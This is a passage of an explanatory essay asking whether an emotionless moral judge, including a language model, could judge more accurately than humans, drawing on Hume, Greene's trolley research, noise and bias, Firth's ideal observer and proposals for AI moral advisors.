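# Whether a moral judge without emotions could be better than human judges

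## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers have argued for about three centuries over the role of feeling in telling right from wrong. David Hume and Adam Smith, the best-known moral sentimentalists, traced approval and blame to sentiment, though both thought people must correct their raw feelings for the influence of their own interests and attachments. Others have suspected that feeling mostly gets in the way and that a judge who felt nothing would judge better. For most of that history, such a judge was a thought experiment. Language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then to answer as assistants, now give moral verdicts that often agree with people's, and many people assume these systems feel nothing.

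A man promises a dying friend that he will scatter her ashes at a lake she loved, a day's drive away. After the funeral he is busy, and weeks later he scatters the ashes in the park near his flat instead. Nobody else knew of the promise. Marta, who never met either of them, reads an account of this and must judge whether what he did was very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly all right. She feels a pang on the dead woman's behalf and answers "very wrong". A language model processes the same account and outputs "a little wrong". If the model never feels anything, what could make its verdict better than Marta's?

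The model's answer could be better than Marta's in several senses. It could be more consistent, since Marta might have said "a little wrong" on a better day, while the model, suppose, would give the same answer every time. It could be free of grudges, whereas Marta may be hard on all promise-breakers because someone once let her down. Or it could be closer to what most people would say, to what a fully informed and impartial person would say, or to the truth about promises, if there is such a truth and it holds whatever anyone feels. Consistency and freedom from grudges look like merits in any judge. Which of the other three senses matters depends on what a moral verdict has to match to be correct, and philosophers disagree about that.

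People disagree about the case itself, too. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, gave adults in Brazil and the United States a very similar case, in which a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is very busy. Only 37% of the adults said that it would bother them to see this. The interviewers also described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right or one of them was bad. Among poorer adults in Recife, in north-east Brazil, 87% said that one was bad, compared with 20% of students at the University of Pennsylvania. The groups had only about 30 people each, and the team recruited them in different ways, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is far too wide for sampling alone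 to explain.

### Affect and moral trackers

*Affect* covers emotions, moods and feelings of approval or aversion, whether or not the person notices them. Marta's pang is affect, and so is irritability from a bad night's sleep, which may influence her answer without her knowing it. *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "sentiment" more broadly, to include desires and plans as well.

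A system is *affect-free* if it has no felt emotion. A stronger definition also rules out any internal state that functions like an emotion, such as one that makes the system dwell on an injury and respond more harshly. A model could meet the ordinary definition but not the stronger one, so anyone relying on the stronger definition needs to say so.

A *moral tracker* is a system whose outputs vary with the moral verdicts it is meant to match, whatever goes on inside it. If the story were changed so that a landslide had closed the only road to the lake, most people's verdicts would presumably soften, and a good tracker's output would soften too. If only the colour of the urn were changed, both should stay the same. The definition leaves open whether the tracker understands anything. A person can also be a tracker, such as a diplomat who knows exactly what will offend his hosts but privately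 finds none of it offensive.

Language models become trackers largely as a by-product of their training. The developer first has the model predict the next word in a huge amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers a little each time to make the actual next word more probable. The text includes novels, advice columns, court reports and forum arguments, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up what people tend to say about broken promises, even if nobody labels any act right or wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could identify moral categories from a model's internal activity with a simple linear test, and takes this to suggest that large-scale statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision.

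A model trained only to predict text continues the page it is given. To make it answer questions, the developer has people compare or rate candidate answers, then adjusts the model so that answers of the kind they preferred become more likely. The developer can also use written principles in this further training. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a request for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than typical human ones. A more direct method is to train a model on moral verdicts and little else. The makers of Delphi, a research system described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States.

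So a model's verdict on the ashes may reflect what people write, what raters like, what a company put in a document, or some mixture of these, and they can conflict. Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *MoReBench* that models favour some moral theories, including act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the happiness it produces, and Kantian deontology, which holds people to duties even when breaking them would do more good. They suggest this may be a side effect of common training methods. A model that leans towards utilitarianism might treat the broken promise lightly, since the dead friend will never know, while one that leans towards Kantian deontology might be stricter than Marta.

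Human feeling can also influence a model through its training material. When Haidt and colleagues interviewed people about harmless but offensive acts, most groups' moral judgments followed how much the acts bothered them more closely than how harmful they thought the acts were. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint, reports the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. When the models were given harmless taboo stories, their ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted their verdicts, and their ratings of harm did not. A system without feelings could still reproduce the verdicts that feelings produce. Whether trained models lack affect is a separate, disputed question.

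### Standard, bias and noise

A *standard* is whatever makes a moral verdict correct, so we measure a judge's accuracy against it. It could be, for example, the majority opinion of some population, the reactions of an ideal observer (an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial), or a moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions.

*Bias* is error that leans the same way across occasions or judges, and that therefore survives averaging. *Noise* is unwanted variation in verdicts on the same case, across occasions or between judges. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote a book on noise with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explained the relation between them to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, with one equation:

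mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors, measured as a standard deviation. (Kahneman also uses "bias" for the mental mechanisms that cause such errors. Only the statistical sense matters for the equation.)

To illustrate the equation, suppose four people rate the wrongness of what the man did on a scale from 0 to 10. They give 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the correct rating is 6. Their errors are −2, 0, 2 and 4, which average 1, so bias² is 1. Their ratings are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from their mean of 7, and the average of the squares of those distances, which is noise², is 5. The mean squared error is 6, the sum of bias² and noise². A model that outputs 9 every time has no noise, but its squared error is 9, so it does worse than the people do on average.

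Then suppose that the correct rating was 9 all along. The noise among the four people stays the same, but their mean squared error rises from 6 to 9, while the model's falls from 9 to 0. The model now ranks ahead of the people, even though none of the answers changed.

Noise is much easier to study than bias because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same case to many people who do the same job and measures how much their answers differ. Nesterak cites a case from the book in which executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the real figure was about 55 percent. One person can also be noisy. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman gives the examples of people who answer a problem differently the second time because they do not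 recognise it, and judges whose sentences vary with the temperature outside.

Whether an error counts as bias or noise can depend on whether we look at one judge or a panel. If Marta is always hard on promise-breakers, averaging ten of her judgments will not correct her severity, so for her it is bias. If she joins a panel with nine others who have leanings of their own, her severity becomes part of the panel's noise, which averaging may reduce.

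Under the definition, differences between judgments count as noise only if they are unwanted. Sibony's example in the same interview is medical. If two doctors give a patient two different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. The same may not hold for Recife and Philadelphia. If one standard covers everyone, the two groups cannot both be right about the neglected grave, and the gap between them contains error. If what a son owes his dead mother depends partly on local customs, some of the gap is not error, and a system that removed it would lose something. An audit can measure how far people differ, but calling the difference noise requires a view about the standard.

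Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, says that algorithms eliminate noise but can still carry over discrimination from their inputs or from what their makers ask them to predict. He is writing about the statistical tools that government agencies use, and his claim about noise fits language models less well. The philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors, whose work the UAB Reporter (2026) describes, cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. Steadiness was an assumption in the story about Marta, and someone would have to check whether an actual model has it.

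### Whether it judges, whether it is accurate, and to what

People who ask whether a model could be a better moral judge often fail to separate three questions: whether the model makes moral judgments at all, whether its verdicts are accurate, and what standard determines their accuracy.

Some views make it easy to answer no to the first question. Many philosophers hold that a moral judgment consists at least partly in an emotion or some other attitude that moves a person to act. If they are right, an affect-free tracker that also wants nothing makes no moral judgments, however good its output. Even sentimentalists disagree about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that people often judge by applying a rule backed by feeling, without feeling anything at the time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives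 a conditional answer: current models lack moral competence if it belongs only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

May instead distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). Competence then depends on which considerations lead to an output, so a system without feelings could in principle be morally competent.

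None of this decides whether the verdicts are right. A tide table can be correct to the minute without having any beliefs, and someone could consistently hold that the model never judges anything but gives more accurate answers than Marta. May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well when many people rely on it, since a model that gets the right answer from irrelevant cues may fail when the cues change. Competence is then evidence of accuracy, but it is not the same thing. The rest of this report is about accuracy and the standard.

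A test that scores a model by its agreement with human verdicts makes those verdicts the standard, and it is easy to do this by accident. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing tests of moral competence in language models and complained that they concentrate on predicting verdicts and neglect moral reasoning. Scoring the reasoning does not by itself avoid a human standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that the newer methods, including that of Kilov and colleagues, still take a human baseline as the ground truth.

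A program trained to predict what a village's amateur forecasters will say about tomorrow's weather could be judged against their forecasts or against the weather itself. It matches their forecasts best when it repeats their mistakes, but repeating them makes it wrong about the weather. Everyone knows that the weather is the standard that matters here, because it either rains or it doesn't. For the ashes, there is no agreed equivalent of the rain to check a verdict against. If human verdicts are the standard, someone still has to say whose, since a model that agreed with most of the poorer adults in Recife about the neglected grave would disagree with most of the students in Philadelphia.

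### Three positions

The debunker holds that many moral feelings come from processes that are not sensitive to moral truth, so beliefs based on those feelings lack justification. An argument of this form is called a debunking argument. If Marta's pang is such a feeling, it gives her no reason to think the man's act very wrong, and a tracker free of its influence might come closer to the truth.

Sentimentalism is a family of views on which moral judgments, moral facts or moral knowledge depend on sentiments. Response-dependence is the version that bears most directly on what makes a moral judgment correct. It holds that breaking a promise is wrong because certain people would respond to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval, under certain conditions. On this view, a model may predict those responses very well, but it cannot improve on them, because a correct judgment is one that matches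 them.

On another view, emotions carry information. Marta may have felt a pang because she noticed something about the case that she could not yet put into words, perhaps that the friend could no longer hold anyone to the promise. Someone who believes this can still agree with the debunker that whether the act is wrong does not depend on what anyone feels. They disagree about whether feelings help a judge recognize that it is wrong. A model without feelings would need another way to detect what Marta noticed, most likely by drawing on the record left by people who did have such feelings.

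## The argument that emotional intuitions are unreliable

Two of the best-known debunkers are the philosopher Peter Singer, in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), and Joshua Greene, a philosopher who became a neuroscientist. Both attack deontology, and especially the habit of testing moral theories against intuitions about particular cases. They trace many of those intuitions to emotional reactions, which they think respond to things that don't matter morally. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), Greene concludes that moral psychology gives us reason to prefer certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories on which only consequences ultimately matter. Neither he nor Singer was defending a judge without emotions, but if they are right about the emotions, such a judge might avoid some of our mistakes.

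### Two processes and two trolley cases

In his 2008 book chapter *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene compares two cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

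Philosophers have mostly looked for a principle that would justify both answers. Greene instead asked what causes them, and proposed a dual-process theory. One process is quick, automatic and emotional, and inclines people towards a particular response, such as "don't do it". The other is slower and more deliberate, and can weigh harms against benefits. Greene thinks deontological verdicts tend to come from the emotional process and consequentialist verdicts from the deliberate one. He classifies verdicts by their content rather than by the reasons behind them, so a person who refuses to push the stranger has given a deontological verdict even if she knows no moral philosophy.

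In his talk *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Manual mode is more flexible than the automatic settings but less efficient. He added that good moral judgment needs both.

Greene and his colleagues tested the theory in two brain-imaging studies, published in 2001 and 2004 and described in Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). The first study scanned nine people in each of two experiments, and the second added 32 more. Each participant read about 60 short scenarios in a scanner that tracks oxygenated blood, a sign of neural activity. Roughly a third of the scenarios were "personal" moral dilemmas, a third were "impersonal" ones, and a third were non-moral choices, such as whether to steer a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips. Participants had up to 46 seconds to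 read each scenario and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

Independent coders had sorted the moral dilemmas beforehand. A dilemma counted as personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm, if the harm fell on a particular person or group, and if it did not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Greene's team summarized this as "me hurt you". The footbridge case meets all three conditions. The switch case fails the third, because the agent only redirects a trolley that was already going to kill someone.

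Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers link to emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and, in the larger study, the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which researchers link to reasoning and working memory. The 2004 study also included hard personal dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a parent must either smother a crying baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone, including the baby. When people approved of the harmful act in such cases, the regions linked to reasoning were more active than when they disapproved.

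Some of the other evidence was weaker than it first appeared. In the 2001 study, answers that approved of a personal act took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 seconds for answers that disapproved. Greene took the delay as a sign that people were overriding an emotion. But Berker points out that some of the dilemmas had an obvious answer. One asked whether an architect may push his boss off a building because the boss makes everyone miserable. Almost everyone quickly said no to cases like that, which pulled down the average time for disapproval. When Greene's team left them out, they found no reliable difference. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene answered a critical reanalysis of the timings by maintaining that a substantial body of research supports the theory. In one later experiment, for example, a distracting task slowed people's consequentialist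 answers to hard dilemmas but not their deontological ones. The theory also predicts that the task would make consequentialist answers less common, but it did not.

The scans are hard to interpret too. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, reviewed the six regions in Greene's emotional network and concluded that only the posterior cingulate is associated solely with emotion. Activity in that region also predicted consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. This is compatible with Greene's view, because he never claimed that consequentialist judgment is free of emotion. He suspects that the emotions behind deontological verdicts work like an alarm, which issues a command, while those behind consequentialist verdicts work like a currency, which registers how much something matters. Berker replies that the only support for this distinction is Greene's own sense of what the cases feel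 like. Berker still thinks something like the dual-process theory may well be true, whereas Dale thinks the present evidence fits almost any interpretation.

### The direct route: irrelevant features

Even if emotion produces deontological verdicts, that alone doesn't make them wrong. Singer and Greene also need to show that the emotion responds to morally irrelevant features. Singer, whom Berker quotes, sees no reason why a method of killing should matter more because our distant ancestors could have used it. Greene suggests that hands-on violence triggers an alarm-like emotional response because such violence is evolutionarily ancient, while harm caused by pulling a lever does not.

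Greene also has evidence from outside the trolley cases. In an experiment by Small and Loewenstein, some people kept a $10 payment and others lost theirs. Those who kept the money could give part of it to an anonymous loser, whose number they drew either before or after deciding how much to give. None of them learned who the recipient was, but those who drew the number first gave 60% more on average. In a follow-up, people who reported more sympathy and pity gave more. It is hard to think of a moral theory on which someone deserves more money because their number has already been drawn.

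Punishment is a more disputed example. Kahneman and colleagues asked people to rate how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely the defendant should be punished. The average ratings for each case had a correlation of 0.98. Baron and Ritov described a company whose vaccine had killed a child. Most respondents wanted the same fine whether the fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine or to stop making a vaccine that did more good than harm. Greene concludes that people punish out of anger and that retributive theories are attempts to justify the anger afterwards. But if outrage is how people recognise that someone deserves punishment, a retributivist would also expect the ratings to be correlated. The donation experiment is better evidence because it varied a feature that nobody defends as morally relevant.

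For trolley cases, Greene has had to revise his account of the irrelevant feature. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in a trolley's path. Someone can push the tray to swing them clear, but it will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, although the act meets all three conditions of "me hurt you". Greene now accepts that the conditions don't work. Greene (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, reports experiments with colleagues on a replacement, personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that directly strikes the victim. With that feature in place, Dale sets out the direct route like this:

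1. Personal force strongly influences people's deontological verdicts on trolley cases.
2. Personal force makes no difference to whether such acts are morally acceptable.
3. Those deontological verdicts are therefore at least somewhat unreliable.

The 2009 experiments support the first premise, but personal force affected people's verdicts only in combination with intention. Many deontologists think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, so the verdicts depended partly on something these deontologists consider morally relevant. Berker adds that participants who were not certain that killing one person would save the five were more likely to condemn the act. Greene's team had anticipated this kind of problem and used a method to control for people's real-world expectations.

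Few people would reject the second premise. Even Berker says no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters in itself whether a killer uses his bare hands. But the conclusion is harder to use against deontology than it looks. If personal force is irrelevant, people are wrong to treat the two trolley cases differently because of it, but this doesn't settle whether they judge pushing too harshly or the switch too leniently. Dale notes that Greene raises this question himself in 2014. A judge unmoved by personal force would treat the two cases alike in that respect, but might approve of both killings or condemn both.

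Berker's main objection is that the argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience. He says it is just as plausible without the word "emotional". We need only ordinary moral judgment, not a brain scanner, to conclude that personal force is irrelevant. A deontologist can make similar judgments against consequentialists, for instance that they ignore the fact that people are separate individuals.

Greene accepts that science cannot settle a moral question without a moral premise. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016) discusses his 2014 example of juries in death-penalty cases. If research finds that race influences their decisions, and we assume it should not, we learn that at least some of the decisions are bad. Greene also wants science to challenge people's values, so he adds the case of Joe and Jane, relatives who were separated in childhood, fall in love as adults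 and take precautions against having children. If people condemn them because of an emotion that evolved to prevent birth defects, and there is no other reason to object, Greene says we should not condemn them.

Lott replies that the evolutionary story adds nothing. The origin of our disgust doesn't weaken a good reason to condemn incest in every case, and if there is no such reason, we should probably give up the blanket condemnation whatever caused the disgust. This reply works if an intuition counts for nothing until someone finds a reason behind it. But many philosophers give intuitions some weight by default, and on their view, learning that we would feel disgust whether or not the act was wrong could remove that weight. Lott himself accepts that research may reveal influences on our verdicts that we would reject on reflection, such as personal force.

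Berker's objection makes the direct route a weaker argument for a judge without emotions. If the argument is just as good without the word "emotional", it counts against any judge influenced by personal force, including a machine that feels nothing, but not against an emotional person who has learned to ignore personal force.

### The indirect route: unfamiliar problems

Greene's second argument does not require him to say which features are irrelevant. It relies instead on how automatic responses become reliable. As Dale and Lott quote him, they work well only when trial and error has shaped them, and this can happen through genes, culture or personal experience. People may inherit a fear of snakes, pick up a fear of guns from those around them, and learn to avoid hot stoves by touching one. Without any such history, it would take what Greene calls a "cognitive miracle" for our instincts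 to be good. The argument then runs:

1. When a problem is unfamiliar, we should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Deontological verdicts come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and consequentialist verdicts mainly from conscious reasoning.
4. So when a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should trust consequentialist verdicts more.

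This argument depends more on psychology than the direct route does, because its third premise is a claim about how verdicts arise. Peter Railton objects that intuitions need not be fast or automatic. In his reply, Greene (2017) agrees with Railton that progress in moral philosophy depends on understanding the mechanisms behind intuitions.

Dale criticizes Greene's category of "unfamiliar" problems, which Greene defines as those with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Greene's examples include climate change, global poverty and trolley dilemmas. Dale answers that every problem mixes old elements with new ones. Someone who has never driven a car can already judge distances and has watched other people drive. Even an old problem such as disease arises in new circumstances each time. People's histories also differ, so climate change may be familiar to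 the daughter of climate scientists and unfamiliar to her friend. Dale finds no threshold that would separate familiar from unfamiliar problems for everyone, and he doubts that people could measure their own familiarity.

Greene claims only to make educated guesses about which problems are unfamiliar. His two signs of an unfamiliar problem are that it arose from recent cultural developments and that people disagree about what to do even though they agree on the non-moral facts. Dale rejects the second sign because people disagree about familiar problems too. But Dale's demand for a threshold between familiar and unfamiliar problems seems too strict. A doctor can trust her first impression less when a disease is rarer, even if no number of past patients separates familiar diseases from unfamiliar ones. It is harder for Greene to show that experience has made our moral responses accurate. We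 learn by trial and error to avoid hot stoves because they burn us, but it isn't obvious what would similarly correct a mistaken moral response.

Lott disputes the claim that deontology rests on automatic responses alone. His example is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. Greene thinks philosophers arrived at this doctrine by summarising their intuitions about cases, so it cannot then justify those intuitions. Lott agrees that a summary would be no justification, but he points out that the philosopher Warren Quinn defends the doctrine in another way. Quinn argues that a person who harms someone as a means treats the victim as material for his own plans, which conflicts with an ideal of people living together as equals. Whether the doctrine is justified therefore depends on whether a defence of this kind succeeds,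 not on how quickly people react to the footbridge case.

Greene could reply that automatic responses also make Quinn's ideal attractive. Lott says that the data don't show this, and participants in the experiments he discusses do judge specific acts. A deontologist could therefore give up her intuition about the footbridge and still hold the general principle that nobody may use a person as a mere tool. The consequentialist also relies on a general principle, that it is better to save more lives, and needs some reason to accept it.

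Neither of Greene's routes gives much reason to discount Marta's pang about the ashes. The man used no force on anyone, and broken promises are a familiar problem. By Greene's account, an automatic response may be a good guide in such a case.

The indirect route also applies to trackers. A language model acquires its responses through training, much as people acquire theirs through experience. Whether or not the model feels anything, it would take a cognitive miracle for its quick verdict to be reliable on a problem unlike anything in its training. If Greene is right, both the model and a person would do better to reason through such a problem.

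### What a judge without feelings would learn from

Even if the debunker is right that the alarm misleads people in the footbridge case, an affect-free tracker would not necessarily judge better. To do so, it would have to avoid picking up the same mistake from somewhere else and detect what matters at least as well as people do, including anything they notice through their feelings. And if the correct verdict depends on the reactions the debunker rejects, the tracker would be wrong to ignore them.

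Systems that learn from human verdicts are likely to pick up the mistake. Call this the inheritance objection: a tracker trained on debunked verdicts copies their content without the feeling that produced them. Suppose people rate the wrongness of an act from 0 to 10, and their ratings follow this pattern:

rating = r + b·p + e

Here r is the correct rating, p is 1 if the act involves personal force and 0 if it does not, b is the extra condemnation that personal force produces, and e is noise that averages zero. A model trained to minimise squared error against these ratings does best by outputting the average for each kind of case, r + b·p, which removes the noise but keeps b.

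Suppose people rate pushing the stranger 8 on average and dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control 5, and the correct rating for both is 5. Then b is 3, and the model outputs people's average of 8 for the push. Training would penalise a model that correctly output 5 for the push, because its mean squared error against people's ratings would be higher by b², which is 9.

According to Berker, Greene accuses deontologists of a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, because they build their theories on intuitions that respond to arbitrary features. The same complaint would apply to the research system Delphi if the human judgments in its training data respond to those features. However, training can average out passing moods that make some people harsher and others more lenient, because these belong in e. A tracker could therefore avoid the effects of Marta's bad night's sleep, but it could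 still copy an alarm that almost everyone shares.

A debunker would therefore have to change the training material. She could, for example, train the model to give the same answer whenever two cases differ only in personal force. She would first have to decide that personal force is irrelevant, and Berker says the whole argument depends on that kind of moral judgment. She would also have to choose the shared answer. If she chose 5, she would be assuming that people judge pushing too harshly, and if she chose 8, that they judge the trapdoor too leniently.

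She could instead train the model on verdicts that people reached through careful reasoning. Greene's view of moral philosophy suggests that this is risky. His 2008 chapter compares deontologists to Alice, who praises her dates for their wit or kindness but only likes men who are at least six feet four. Lott notes that by 2014 Greene was making a different charge, that deontologists adjust their principles to fit their intuitions. If either charge is true, some of the most careful moral writing is rationalisation, and a model trained on it could learn to defend the debunked verdicts as well as repeat them.

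The most thorough solution is to leave moral verdicts out of the training data. The developer could train a model to predict how acts will affect people's lives and health, then rank the acts by those effects. The ranking would not treat pushing someone as worse than pulling a lever if the results were the same. But this method assumes consequentialism, and someone would have to decide how much a death counts against years of pain. Greene suspects that people make such trade-offs with the currency-like emotions, so the weights may still come from human feelings, though ones he is more willing to trust.

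## The dispassionate judge as an ideal

Other philosophers have tried to describe an ideal judge, one without the faults that Greene and Singer find in human judges. The best-known attempt is "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), in which the American philosopher Roderick Firth tried to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, calling an act wrong means, roughly, that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The theory doesn't require such an observer to exist, and Firth remarked that any plausible description of one would be a partial description of God.

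*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the observer's six traits. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts, so it knows everything about the man, his dying friend and the ashes except whether the man did wrong. Firth could not give it only the morally relevant facts, because selecting them would have required an idea of what is moral, which is what he was trying to define. The observer is also omnipercipient, meaning it can picture and use all these facts at once. It is disinterested (it favours nobody merely for being that particular person), dispassionate and consistent. In every other respect it is normal, like an average human being.

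### An observer who has to react

The word "dispassionate" is difficult because it can be read in two ways. Giubilini and Savulescu take it to mean unaffected by emotions, including love and compassion. A narrower reading would rule out only emotions directed at particular people, such as envy of a rival or fondness for a friend. Since an average person pities strangers and gets angry at cruelty, an observer who is otherwise normal would also do so on the narrower reading, but not on Giubilini and Savulescu's.

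The choice matters because the theory is response-dependent. Kawall explains that acts are right on such theories because an ideal observer would have a favourable attitude towards them. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who discussed Firth's theory in 1955, took this reaction to be something like a feeling of approval. An observer with no emotions could never have that feeling, so nothing would be right on that view.

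If the observer's reaction to the broken promise is a cool judgment that breaking it was wrong, the theory is circular, because it explains "wrong" in terms of a judgment about wrongness. A preference might work better, since an observer could perhaps prefer, without feeling anything, that people keep their promises. Such an observer would be affect-free in the ordinary sense, but it might not meet the stronger definition, because its preference would do some of what an emotion does in people.

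The philosopher Jonathan Harrison suggested a revised ideal observer theory, based on the idea of an ideal moral reaction, in which the being who reacts must be dispassionate. *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (Rankin, 2010) argues that this being must be passionate, because passion supplies a motive to act and brings ethical decisions within human grasp. These are reasons to think people would care about a passionate observer's verdict and could use it, but they don't show that such an observer would be more accurate than a dispassionate one.

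Brandt objected to Firth's absolutism. Firth wanted moral statements to make no reference, even a hidden one, to the speaker's own outlook. Brandt suggested that a relativist version could keep most of the theory's other features. The case for a relativist version is that two observers could have all six traits and still react differently. If an average adult from the poorer parts of Recife and an average student from Philadelphia were both made omniscient and impartial, the adult might still condemn the son who neglects his mother's grave, while the student might not. The requirement that the observer be "normal in every other respect" doesn't settle which is the ideal observer.

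*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's account of moral disagreement. If Marta calls an act wrong and her neighbour calls it all right, but each is describing only their own reaction, they aren't really disagreeing. On Firth's theory they are, because both are talking about how the same ideal observer would react. This works only if all ideal observers would react alike, so it doesn't answer someone who doubts that they would.

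### An adviser that works from the user's own values

Harrison also complained that nothing fits Firth's description of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu agree that no human does, and they propose software, an "artificial moral advisor", that would come closer. They side with Brandt on relativism, at least for practical purposes, and let the user choose the moral standard.

The user can enter principles directly, such as a concern for animal welfare, or answer questions about particular situations so that the software can infer her rules. She can also choose a version that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. A panel of experts would set some limits in advance, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. The advisor then gathers facts, estimates the outcomes of the options and ranks them by how well they fit her principles. Its advice is therefore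 conditional, stating what she ought to do if she holds those principles.

Giubilini and Savulescu want the advisor to make up for failings at every stage of a decision. People lack information, so someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin leads to a recycling plant. They also misjudge the information they have, and fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. They depart from principles they accept, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of committed egalitarians. Even after judging well, they may act badly, through weakness of will or because low blood sugar has made them aggressive. Governments have similar failings. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, despite their higher rates of illness and death.

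Many philosophers and psychologists consider emotion essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that emotions matter for what they do, and that software could do much of this better. Emotions stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, and the advisor would make those calculations. Emotions also draw attention to morally relevant features, and the advisor would point these out too. But it would look only for features relevant to the user's standards. If Marta had never entered anything about promises to the dead, it might not mention the ashes, whereas her pang could show her that she cares about such promises.

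Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the advisor could not replace emotion in the role Hume gave it, as the attitude of approval or disapproval with which a person accepts a moral claim. Emotions also move people to act on their judgments. To help users do so, they suggest adding sensors that would warn a user when her physical state might distort her decisions. So even with an emotionless advisor, the person taking the advice would still have emotions.

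Sometimes the advice would be hard to accept. A user who enters utilitarian principles may be advised to give most of her income to charity. She can then give more than she used to, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, because it makes her compare her principles with her intuitions and adjust one or the other.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, reply that people have no fixed set of principles to enter. They describe two systems in the brain that assign value to actions. One attaches a learned value to the action itself, and the other estimates the value of its expected outcomes. How much each contributes depends on time, experience, incentives and the complexity of the task, so the same person can respond differently to problems with the same structure. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person can never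 report her true values free of bias. Values also change with events, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder.

If they are right, the user may have no stable principles for the advisor's advice to match. They also regard this flexibility as vital, because people have to adapt to new situations. Some of it surely is, since Marta should judge the man less harshly if a landslide closed the road to the lake. But it is much harder to see any value in an answer that changes with the wording of the question.

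Liu and colleagues also doubt that people would use the advice well. Deciding whether to accept it is itself a moral judgment, open to the same biases as any other. They cite experiments in which people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended on whether it matched their existing political and moral intuitions. If the software learned from the advice its user accepted, it could come to reinforce the views she already held. If she accepted all of its advice, she might lose the skill of judging for herself. These are good reasons to doubt that the advisor would improve people's conduct, but they don't show that its advice would be inaccurate.

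Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrow field such as healthcare, which has trained ethicists, plenty of data and four widely used principles: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. They still expect difficulties. Giubilini and Savulescu had cited IBM's Watson, which recommended diagnoses and treatments, as an example of what software could do. Liu and colleagues report that IBM shelved the project in 2020. They say Watson had given "unsafe and incorrect" advice on cancer treatment, and because it was designed only to maximise disease-free survival, it could not account for what individual patients valued.

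### Correcting judgments about kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a medical system that does not ask its users to state their principles in full. They begin with a transplant surgeon who woke at 3 a.m. to the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want software that predicts what such a surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. They plan to build it in stages:

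1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney and which should not.
2. They clarify the answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed.
3. They ask new participants to check the edited list, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial ones.
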